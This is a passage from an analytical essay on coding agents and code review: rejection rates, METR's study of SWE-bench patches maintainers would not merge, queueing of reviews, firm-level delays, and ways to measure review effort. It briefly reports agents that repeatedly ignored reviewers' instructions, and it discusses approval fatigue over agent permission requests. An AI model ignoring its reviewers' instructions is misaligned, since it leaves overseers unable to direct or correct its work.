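Both hand-annotated samples therefore contain many pull requests that people never properly considered, and comparatively few that a reviewer examined and found wrong. But a bug doesn't have to lead to rejection, because someone can fix it. Of the revised Claude Code pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied, nearly half had bugs fixed, 27.1% were refactored and 23.4% had their style corrected. Studies of rejected pull requests leave out these revised ones, so they understate how often reviewers find problems in agents'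 code.

### What the 46.41% figure shows

Abujadallah and colleagues report that 1,497 of the four agents' 3,225 fixes (46.41%) were rejected. The denominator probably excludes pull requests that were still open, since Ehsani and colleagues count 3,768 fixes by the same agents in the same subset. With 3,768 as the denominator, the rejection rate is 39.7%.

The figure also excludes Codex, because the researchers could not tell from its label how much it had contributed to each fix. Codex wrote more fixes than the other four agents combined, and maintainers merged 82% of them. With Codex included, at most about 28% of all submitted fixes were rejected. So the 46.41% figure is fair for decided fixes by the other four agents in mid-2025, but much too high for agents in general.

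The researchers also measured the size of rejected fixes, as a sign of wasted review, using code churn, the number of lines added and removed. Median churn was highest for technical problems, at 293 lines, followed by relevance and then implementation problems, at 103 lines. It was zero for provider failures, which include pull requests with no code. Median comments per pull request ranged from one to 4.5 across the categories, compared with two for merged fixes. From this they conclude that almost half of all comments on fixes were wasted.

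These numbers show that agents produced a lot of code that nobody used, but they are much weaker evidence of how much time people spent. Churn counts the lines an agent wrote, and a reviewer who sees a failed build may not read any of them. The category with the most churn consists mainly of failed builds and tests, so reviewers may well have read less of it than its size suggests. A developer can also lose an hour to an unresponsive agent that produces no lines.

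The median comment counts can't establish what share of all comments went to rejected fixes either, because two categories can have the same median while one contains a few very long arguments. Comments on a rejected fix also aren't always wasted. A reviewer who stops a faulty fix has done something useful, and remarks on a superseded fix may have improved its replacement. To measure waste, researchers would need to know how long people spent on each rejection and have some idea of what they learned from it.

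### What the reasons imply

A test failure and a duplicate each count as one rejection, but a team would respond to them differently. The table below regroups the rejection counts from the two hand-annotated samples by the kind of problem involved.

| Kind of problem | Ehsani and colleagues, 562 pull requests of all kinds | Abujadallah and colleagues, 306 bug fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Defective code | 133 (24%) | 43 (14%) |
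| Unwanted code, correct or not | 166 (30%) | 29 (9%) |
| Poor fit with the project | 13 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Failure of process | 22 (4%) | 27 (9%) |
| Inactivity or no stated reason | 228 (41%) | 204 (67%) |

Defective code includes failed tests, wrong or incomplete implementations and misread requirements. Better agents or better instructions could reduce it.

Unwanted code includes duplicates, low-priority fixes and features the project doesn't want. Much of it may work, but a maintainer who already has another solution has no reason to check. A more capable agent wouldn't necessarily help, because the mistake is in the choice of task.

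The third group covers changes submitted to the wrong branch or repository, or without the contributor agreement the project requires. It is small partly because people can correct a poor fit during review, and partly because the categories overlap. For example, Ehsani and colleagues use "This is a LOT to review" to illustrate an unwanted feature, though the complaint is about size. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* has a separate category for oversized pull requests, one of seven reasons that its annotators found only among agents' changes. Another of the seven is a lack of confidence in AI, which can lead to rejection regardless of the code.

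Process failures include crashed agents, exhausted usage limits, pull requests opened only as tests, and agents that repeatedly ignored a reviewer's instructions.

Software could catch some of these problems before a person looks at the pull request. A project can hold back a pull request until its tests pass, its author has signed the contributor agreement and it targets the right branch. In Ehsani and colleagues' sample, these three checks would cover at most 105 of the 562 rejections (19%). Failing checks are already a useful warning, since each additional one is associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. Copilot's pull requests are an exception to this automatic screening because, by default, their tests don't run until a person approves the run.

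Searching for existing work on the same problem could also catch some duplicates. Adding all 142 would bring the total to 247 (44%), but a search would not catch them all. In one duplicate that Ehsani and colleagues cite, the maintainer had combined several changes into a pull request with a higher number, which means it was opened later, so a search at the time of submission would not have found it.

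A person has to decide whether a feature is wanted, but the maintainers can do this before the agent starts. Someone still has to read the agent's code to find changes that pass their tests but are faulty or unsuitable.

### Why passing tests does not predict acceptance

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has estimated how common such code is. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks built from real problems in 12 open-source projects. For each task, the agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. An automated grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, and the agent's change, or patch, passes only if every test succeeds.

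In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written patches without knowing where they came from. Two maintain scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest, and the patches addressed 95 tasks from these projects. Of these patches, 265 had passed the grader. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

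The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. Standards may have changed since the original decision, and maintainers differ in what they accept. METR therefore divides the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50% of the human baseline.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

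Some of the refused patches didn't solve the problem or had bugs that the tests missed. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, were too verbose, or ignored the project's conventions. Tests cover only the behaviour their writers thought to check, and they generally don't check whether the next developer will be able to understand the code. Newer models didn't always improve on both test results and code quality. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, acceptance barely rose, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.

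Tests can also fail correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some tests in the original SWE-bench did so because they were too specific, a problem that SWE-bench Verified was meant to solve. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader. To check this, it had them review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task. In this sample, failing the tests was a much more reliable sign of a bad patch than passing them was of a good one.

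METR's result isn't a rejection rate, because a request for changes normally starts a revision, and the agents had only one attempt and no feedback. The closest measure to it from real projects is the share of pull requests that merge without revision. The study also leaves out unwanted work, since every task was a problem the project had already chosen to fix. The duplicate and abandoned pull requests on GitHub are in addition to the problems METR's maintainers found.

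The setting was artificial in other ways. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The changes were small. The human patches averaged about 17 changed lines, well below the medians for most categories of rejected fixes in AIDev.

The study covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The gap between tests and maintainers appeared to widen by 9.6 points a year over that period. The estimate drops to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at release, so it is unclear whether the gap was growing or shrinking. METR also expects that better prompting could remove many of the code-quality problems.

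## How long changes wait for and spend in review

A change that reviewers accept can still take days to reach the shared code. The delay starts with the pickup time and the review span, which ends at the final approval. The change may then wait to be merged.

Suppose an agent opens a pull request at 10:00 on Monday. A colleague comments at 10:00 on Tuesday, approves a corrected version at 16:00 on Wednesday and merges it at 10:00 on Thursday. The pickup time is 24 hours, the review span is 30 hours and the delay before merging is 18 hours.

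Each part can grow for its own reasons. Pickup time grows when reviewers are busy or asleep, or when nobody feels responsible for the change. The review span includes the time the author or agent takes to make corrections, so it can grow even if the reviewer always responds immediately. After approval, slow tests, a conflict with another change or a scheduled release may still delay the change. Studies use "review time" for various combinations of these parts, so a figure is hard to interpret without its start and end points.

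### Averages, clocks and unfinished reviews

Suppose five pull requests wait 1, 1, 2, 3 and 93 hours for a first review. The median wait is 2 hours and the mean is 20. The median describes an ordinary change, but the mean is better for estimating the total delay because it can be multiplied by the number of pull requests.

The mean pickup time and mean review span add up to the mean total time, but the medians generally don't add up to the median total. Suppose three pull requests have pickup times of 1, 2 and 10 hours and review spans of 10, 1 and 2 hours, respectively. Both medians are 2 hours, which add up to 4, but the totals are 11, 3 and 12 hours, so the median total is 11.

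The median can fall while a team's existing work slows down. If an agent adds a hundred one-line fixes that developers merge within minutes, those fixes pull the median down even if everything else waits longer.

Durations also depend on which hours the researcher counts. A pull request that opens at 17:00 on Friday and gets its first review at 10:00 on Monday has waited 65 calendar hours. If the reviewer works from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, it has waited one working hour. Calendar hours are the right measure of how long users wait for a fix, and working hours of how promptly reviewers respond. The difference matters more with agents, which can open pull requests at night and on weekends. A team that runs its agents overnight may see its pickup time rise in calendar hours even though its reviewers respond as promptly as before.

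Dropping pull requests that are still open also biases measured waits, because these include the slowest ones. Suppose ten pull requests open on the same day. Reviewers pick up six of them a day later, and the other four are still waiting when a researcher collects the data on day 30. The mean pickup time for the six is 1 day. Counting the other four at 30 days each raises the mean to 12.6 days, and the true mean will be higher still. The median of all ten is 1 day however long those four wait, which is a good reason to report it too.

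The same bias makes the latest months in a dataset look the fastest, because only the quick reviews have finished. Survival analysis can correct for this. For pickup time, the outcome is the first human review, and merging or closing without one is a competing outcome. Such cases are common, as most agent-authored pull requests in AIDev's curated subset have no recorded review. An average pickup time there would cover only a minority of the agents' pull requests.

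### Why waits grow faster than the number of changes

Suppose a team can review an average of 10 pull requests a day and receives an average of 8. Some will still have to wait because they arrive unevenly. If 4 arrive on Monday and 12 on Tuesday, the team can't use Monday's spare time to review Tuesday's extra pull requests.

In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a pull request's arrival to the end of its review is

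average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both rates per day. With 8 arrivals a day, the average time is 1 / (10 − 8), or 0.5 days. With 9.5 arrivals, it is 1 / (10 − 9.5), or 2 days. Arrivals have risen by 19% and the average time has quadrupled. The reviewing itself takes a tenth of a day in both cases, so the wait before it has risen from 0.4 days to 1.9. The average number of pull requests in the system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time, and it has risen from 4 to 19. With 9.9 arrivals a day, the average time would be 10 days. With 10 or more, the queue would grow without limit.

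The formula assumes that one reviewer, or a team that works like one, takes pull requests from a single queue and never rests while any are waiting. It also assumes that pull requests arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate, and that nobody abandons one. Review times follow an exponential distribution with a constant average, so most reviews are short and a few are very long. Both rates have to stay the same until the queue settles, which can take months when pull requests arrive almost as fast as the reviewer can handle them.

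Real reviewers don't fit most of these assumptions. They may hurry when the queue is long, or approve changes they haven't read, which shortens the wait but makes the review less thorough. At the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests. If a team is already using more than half of its review capacity and its load doubles, the formula predicts that the queue will grow without limit unless the team finds more time for review or spends less time on each change.

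Revisions also use up review capacity. If reviewers send back 10% of the pull requests they read, and each returns to the queue after correction, the team can finish only 9 changes a day instead of 10. With 8 new ones arriving each day, the average time doubles from 0.5 days to 1 day, not counting the time spent on corrections. If reviewers send back 15%, the average time is 2 days. At 20%, the queue never stops growing. A modest fall in the quality of submitted code can therefore lengthen waits as much as a large rise in volume.

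### Chen and Stratton's study of 655 firms

The best evidence on how coding agents affect these delays inside companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. The paper uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data combine GitHub activity with calendars, staff records, records of AI use and tasks (called "issues") from the task-tracking program Jira.

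*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) is a working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. Its 14 November 2026 version covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026.

Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, comparing firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. To support the parallel trends assumption, they point out that buying such tools involves security checks, legal approval and small trials, and that how long this takes varies between firms for reasons plausibly unrelated to their growth.

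This is a reasonable defence, but a firm might still buy coding agents in the same month it raises its output targets. The comparison group also shrinks over time. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* (2026) reports that 95% of firms in an earlier version of the study, which ended in March 2026, had coding agents. That left few firms without agents to compare against in the latest months.

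That earlier version, which the press covered in October, gives smaller effects. The table compares the two.

| After a firm adopts coding agents | Earlier version, data to March 2026 | November version, data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to merge | +49% | not given by Woodruff |
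| Time from submission to approval | not given in the October reports | +56.1% |
| Pickup time | not given in the October reports | +59.9% |
| Review span | not given in the October reports | +58.5% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

In the earlier version, the mean time from submission to merge rose 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026). Because these figures are means, they are not directly comparable with the 3.9-hour median that Li and colleagues give for people's merged pull requests on public GitHub, which helps explain why they are so much longer. The 49% and 56.1% increases have different end points, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the delay grew between versions. The later data may also include better agents and more experienced users, and they cover a different set of firms.

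The November estimates for waiting are slightly inconsistent. If time to approval consists of pickup time and review span, its percentage increase should lie between theirs, but 56.1% is lower than both. The three estimates probably cover somewhat different sets of pull requests. They are still close enough to show that pickup time and review span both grew by more than half.

Chen and Stratton also estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. With 35.7% more pull requests, this implies only about 6% more review labour per pull request, if the two estimates are comparable. Most of the increase in the review span would then be idle time between rounds. Woodruff calls the review span "active review" and concludes that the typical firm responds to agents by putting more effort into reading code. The longer span is weak evidence for that, because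 it includes time when a pull request is waiting for an answer, such as over a weekend.

The rise in comments is a more convincing sign of attention, but AI reviewers may have written many of the comments. In the earlier version, AI wrote 23.3% of review comments. If the 35% increase includes AI comments and AI wrote none before adoption, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4%.

Review capacity also depends on who knows the code. In the November version, reviewers were already familiar with the code in 82.8% of reviews. Limiting reviews to people who know the code can make them take longer than total capacity suggests. Suppose two reviewers can each handle 5 pull requests a day and 8 arrive. If both can review anything, a pull request spends an average of about 0.56 days waiting and in review. If each knows only half of the code and receives 4 pull requests a day, the average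 is 1 day.

### Whether review holds back finished work

With agents, these firms produced 35.7% more pull requests but resolved only about 13.7% more issues. The estimates in the August 2026 version had ruled out a gain of more than 12% in issues resolved. Chen and Stratton had also checked whether issues were getting bigger, which would hide a rise in output, by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. They found no evidence that the average predicted time had changed.

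A longer review doesn't by itself explain the gap. If every change takes ten days instead of seven, a firm finishes its first changes three days later and then completes as many each month as before. Output falls only if the backlog keeps growing, reviewers reject more changes, or reviews take time from other work. The shift in labour suggests that the last of these happened. Woodruff emphasises faulty work that reviewers catch and send back, which is also plausible, since the share of pull requests needing revision nearly doubled in the earlier version.

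But some of the gap may have nothing to do with review. Developers with agents may split an issue into more pull requests than before, or use the agents to tidy code that no Jira issue mentions. Either would raise the number of pull requests per issue without any being held up in review.

*Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* (2026) reports that one senior engineer told the researchers there is only one bottleneck at a time and that faster coding moves it elsewhere. In *TBM 427*, cutlefish disputes this, arguing that product development also involves deciding, learning and coordinating, and rarely has one obvious bottleneck whose removal lets everything flow. His objection is a good reason not to expect faster review to turn all the extra code into finished software, but it doesn't cast doubt on the measured increase in waiting.

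Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, and the estimate was slightly negative. Reviewers may have caught the additional faults, or there may have been few to catch. Woodruff notes that the paper has no data on outages, which can matter far more than the number of bug reports. He also suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than average, in which case other firms may have done worse.

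Chen and Stratton use a model of software production to project output over five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%, to about 2.8 times the level in the first scenario. These projections show how much output depends on review if the model is right. They aren't additional evidence that review limits output, because the model assumes that limit.

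### From code written to software released

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures a similar gap on public GitHub. The study follows more than 100,000 developers and combines their public activity with Microsoft's internal records of AI use. It matches each developer who adopts an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. The comparison uses the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

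The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding supervised agents, which work alongside the developer, brought the increase to about 140%, and adding autonomous agents, which complete a task on their own, brought it to 180%.

The gains shrink at each step towards finished software. With all three generations of tools, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, changed 3.9 times as many files and made 2.8 times as many commits. They opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, worked in 1.5 times as many repositories and published 1.3 times as many releases (numbered versions for people to use). Infobae's *Por qué la IA acelera tu trabajo pero no tu empresa* (2026) gives larger figures for what may be an updated version of the study, with more than 500,000 developers and 240% more code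 changes a week, but the increase in releases is still 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further human effort, such as review, coordination and design decisions. How much of a gain carries through to the next stage depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, so producing more code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. For example, if AI-written code becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers will use only about 2.5% more of it for each hour of that effort.

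The consequences are easier to see in numbers. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while people put the same effort as before into the next. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

(θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the next stage's output depends on what it receives. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it further than that. If the elasticity were 1, doubling the code would raise output by 41%, and there would be no upper limit.

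### How much of the gap comes from review

Review surely causes some of the gap between code and releases, but the study can't show how much. Most of the gap arises before anyone submits the code. Lines of code rise 6.9 times as much as pull requests (17.3 divided by 2.5), while pull requests rise only 1.9 times as much as releases (2.5 divided by 1.3). Colleagues reviewing pull requests can't cause the first, larger gap. Developers checking their own agents' work could, but so could agents that write verbose code.

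The second drop reflects both review and decisions about what to build and when to release it. A project that publishes a new version every month may put twice as many changes into each one, and its release count would stay flat even if every change passed review without delay.

The elasticity doesn't isolate review either. Demirer and colleagues infer it from how the gains shrink between stages, and the human effort in their model includes coordination and design as well as review. The model also assumes that a person must review AI output before it is useful, except in stages that AI has fully automated. On public GitHub, developers merge many agent-authored changes with no recorded review, though they may have checked the code privately first.

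muratbuffalo (2026), in a blog post that is also called *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, doubts that programming forms a neat sequence from lines to releases at all, since a single commit often changes fifty files. He still finds the sequence useful for showing where people have to approve and coordinate the work.

The study's evidence from app marketplaces points to another limit, unrelated to review. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, especially on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or people need more time to discover them.

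Chen and Stratton's study is better evidence on the effect of review because it measures the delay directly and covers private companies. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out most software that companies build for their own use or for other businesses. In both studies, agents increased finished work by much less than they increased the amount of code.

### Where the 91% figure comes from

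Articles about AI and code review also cite a much larger figure, a 91% increase in review time. Votazz's *AI Writes Half Your Code Now* (2026) repeats it and credits only "one 2026 analysis". Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* traces it to Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. Faros AI published the figure in June 2025, using telemetry (automatically collected activity data) from more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams.

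The figure is therefore older than Votazz's description suggests, and it is weak evidence about today's coding agents. Anthropic had released Claude Code only that February, and GitHub's Copilot agent had appeared in May, so most of the AI use in the data must have involved earlier tools, such as autocomplete and chatbots.

"Review time" is also ambiguous. A 91% increase could mean that pull requests waited longer for a reviewer, took longer to get from first review to approval, or both. It doesn't mean that reviewers worked 91% more.

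Even with a clear definition, a before-and-after figure includes differences that would have arisen without AI. Teams grow, projects get more complicated, and new customers with slower reviews join a vendor's sample. Comparing teams that use AI heavily with teams that don't can also mislead, because the heavy users may have had more work or larger code changes to begin with.

Chen and Stratton's data also come from a vendor, Jellyfish, but they compare each change with what happened at other firms over the same months. Jellyfish checked their manuscript only for confidential information. Their estimate of 56.1% for the time to approval is safer to quote than 91% and, unlike the 91% figure, concerns coding agents.

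### LinearB's figures on agents' pull requests

More recent data from LinearB, another vendor, comes from its 2026 benchmarks, which cover 2.7 million pull requests by 83,000 developers at 253 organisations, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. Developers who used AI on at least 75% of their coding days merged 96% more pull requests a week than a year earlier, while those who didn't use AI merged 3.6% fewer.

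The developers in this comparison chose how much AI to use, so the difference-in-differences of about 100 percentage points may not be entirely due to AI. Someone who starts a new project with a lot of code to write may use AI on most days and merge many more pull requests, partly because of the AI and partly because of the project. ETN likewise cautions that the figures don't prove AI caused the whole difference.

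Agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review as others did. This figure comes from Business News This Week's *LinearB launches Agentic Studio* (2026), a press release for a product that LinearB sells to speed up software delivery. The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying times, since waiting five hours instead of one matters much less than waiting ten days instead of two. ETN suggests that one cause is that an autonomous agent's change may have no clear owner to find a reviewer and see it through. Size could be another cause, since AI-assisted pull requests were 2.6 times as large as unassisted ones at the 75th percentile.

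LinearB's merge figures are more informative because they use a fixed follow-up period. In the best-performing organisations, 79% of agents' pull requests merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. In weaker organisations, the share for agents was 37%. Pull requests still open after 30 days count as unmerged, so slow review lowers these percentages. Rejections lower them too, and the figures don't separate the two.

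On public GitHub, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that the median time to merge was shorter for agents' pull requests than for people's in every month they studied, both across all merged pull requests and at the level of individual projects. This finding and the previous one could both be right. Agarwal and colleagues count only merged pull requests, so an agent's change that waits for weeks and is then closed without being merged doesn't affect their median. Developers on public GitHub also often merge their own agent's work within minutes, while companies more often require a colleague's approval.

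Reviews can also be slow for reasons unrelated to agents. According to the press release, Kraken, a LinearB customer, found that time zones and reviewer availability were slowing its reviews, not large changes. It then cut its 90th-percentile review time, the time that the slowest tenth of reviews exceed, by more than half in four months. This is also a vendor's before-and-after figure, but it shows why a team should look at pickup time separately before deciding that it needs more reviewers or fewer changes.

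Comparing agents' pull requests with people's can't show how much agents slow a team down, because both usually wait for the same reviewers. If reviewers take pull requests in order of arrival, a large increase in agent-authored changes delays both groups equally, so their average waits would be the same even if both had quadrupled. Measuring that shared delay requires comparing whole teams or firms, as Chen and Stratton do.

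## How much human attention checking takes

Review effort is the total number of working minutes people spend reading, testing, discussing or correcting a change. Waiting times don't measure this. If a developer tests an agent's change for 15 minutes before submitting it, and two colleagues then read it for 10 minutes each, the review effort is 35 minutes. The time the agent spends working doesn't count if the developer is doing something else.

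Researchers have rarely measured review effort for agent-authored pull requests directly. None of the studies described here timed reviewers working on these pull requests. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, but the estimate covers whole firms and doesn't give minutes per change. The most detailed timings are of developers checking AI output before they submit it, while the evidence on reviewers is mainly survey answers and written comments.

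### Ways to measure working minutes

Screen recordings give the most detail. Someone watches the video afterwards and labels each stretch as, for example, writing code, running tests or reading the AI's output. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, labelled 143 hours of video this way, using 27 categories and a resolution of about 10 seconds. The method is labour-intensive, and many recordings turn out unusable. The researchers dropped 54 of their 128 labelled recordings because the video was faulty, the developer had broken the rules, or the video's length differed too much from the time the developer had reported. A recording also can't show whether someone looking at a still page is thinking about the code, and it misses conversations away from the screen.

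A review tool can log each time someone opens a file, scrolls or types. This is easy enough to do for a whole company, but the researcher needs a rule for converting the logged moments into minutes. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses one such rule for conversations with Claude Code. It counts every 10-minute window in which the user typed at least one message. A developer who types at 9:01, 9:04 and 9:27 is counted as working for 20 minutes. A developer who types at 9:01 and then reads the agent's code until 9:30 is counted as working for only 10, the same as one who types at 9:01 and then stops working.

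Eye tracking can distinguish reading from having a page open, because it records which lines a person looks at and for how long. It can't show whether the person understood those lines. It also requires special equipment, so it suits experiments better than everyday work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Huang et al. that combined eye tracking with brain imaging. The 37 students who took part reviewed changes labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. They accepted the machine-labelled changes slightly less often, but the label referred to an automated repair tool that predates today's language models.

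In a time diary, people write down what they did and for how long. Diaries can include conversations and work away from the screen, but people forget short tasks, such as a two-minute look at a pull request between meetings. Agents make diaries harder to keep. In a later study by METR (2026), some developers had trouble reporting how long a task took because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran.

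Surveys cover longer periods and can reach many more people, but they rely on memory, and the answers can mix what people do with what they would like to do. For example, *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time reviewing code, or just under three hours of a 40-hour week. This helps in judging how much more review developers would tolerate, but it isn't an estimate of how much they do now.

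Researchers who have only the public record must use proxies for reviewers' attention, such as the number of comments, review rounds or changed lines. Comment counts leave out reviewers who read without commenting. Zhong et al., cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that AI-written code goes through more review rounds than human-written code, but a round can take a minute or an hour. Changed lines are a poor measure of review time because a reviewer can skim a thousand repetitive lines faster than ten lines of intricate logic. According to Houck, the number of lines per diff landed by a person at Meta rose by 106% in a year. Together with the 51% rise in diffs per developer, this suggests roughly three times as many lines per developer, but it doesn't show that reviewers spent three times as long reading.

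Most of these methods also leave out the time lost to interruptions. Suppose a developer stops her own work to review a pull request for ten minutes and then needs another ten to remember where she was. The review tool's log contains the first ten minutes at most. A recording of her whole day would include the other ten, but whoever labels it would probably count them as programming.

### METR's trial with early-2025 tools

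Becker and colleagues at METR used recordings in a randomised trial of AI tools between February and June 2025. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much, but it remains an unusually detailed record of how developers check AI output before submitting it.

The researchers recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had high standards for contributions. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

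The list of tasks was fixed in advance, so AI couldn't appear to raise productivity just by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pull requests. Developers reported how long they worked on each task, including time spent on corrections after a colleague reviewed the pull request.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for this. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study they still believed it had saved them 20%, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

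Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks that allowed AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. In a two-hour task, which was about the average length, that is around 11 minutes of reviewing and cleanup and 5 minutes of waiting.

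The 9% figure probably understates the time spent checking. Much of the time developers spent running AI-written code to see if it worked would fall under a separate category, testing and debugging. The figure also excludes colleagues' reviews of the finished pull requests, since the researchers recorded only the developers doing the tasks.

The 44% acceptance rate isn't comparable with the merge rates of pull requests either. Developers discarded the other suggestions privately, so the repository would not show the time spent on them. One developer said he wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he undid all of its changes and solved it himself.

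### METR's later results

METR started a second study in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. This time, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

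METR believes the true time savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date, but the new study doesn't give a reliable replacement.

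METR analyzed 5,305 Claude Code conversations by seven of its staff members from January 2026. This method doesn't require finding people who will work without AI, but it relies on a guess at how long the work would have taken without it. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same tasks, and METR divided this estimate by the time the staff spent, using the 10-minute rule. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

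METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. It checked the model against only 34 human estimates, and the model was typically off by a factor of two or three, usually overestimating the time. People also use agents for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Epoch AI, another research organisation, similarly points out in its study of engineers using Codex that the engineers would have built less or something different without AI.

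The staff member with the highest figure averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Running several agents at once makes review effort much harder to measure, because a person may be checking one agent's work while instructing another. The 10-minute rule counts each window once however many agents are running, so it gives a reasonable total for the person but can't divide that total between changes. It also doesn't separate checking from writing instructions.

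Self-reported gains from AI have remained large. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial in which developers had misjudged their own speed.

### Approving and interrupting an agent's work

Developers can also check an agent's work while it is in progress. Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic suggests that approval can become a habit, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people's tendency to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic has made a mode with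 fewer requests the default on several of its plans.

The 97% figure is consistent with inattention but doesn't prove it. If 97% of the requests are for safe, routine commands, a user who reads every one carefully will approve the same share. Distinguishing careful review from inattention would require a test that includes requests known to be harmful and measures what share of them users approve. The figure also comes from a company that was explaining why it had reduced the number of requests.

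Answering an agent's requests for permission may take only a few minutes in total but interrupt the developer many times. If an agent asks 40 times in an afternoon and each answer takes five seconds, the total is just over three minutes. But the developer has to either stop other work up to 40 times or sit and watch the agent.

Experienced users more often give the agent permission in advance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from early 2026, in which new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced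 users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but people who go on to use Claude Code 750 times may have worked differently from the start. The interruption rate is also a weak measure of attention, because a developer who watches an agent for an hour and sees no reason to stop it has the same rate as one who has left the room.

If developers check less while the agent is working, reviewing pull requests becomes more important for finding mistakes, and there may be more pull requests to review. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the new mode submit about 25% more pull requests than those who don't. These customers chose to use it, so the mode may not have caused the whole difference.

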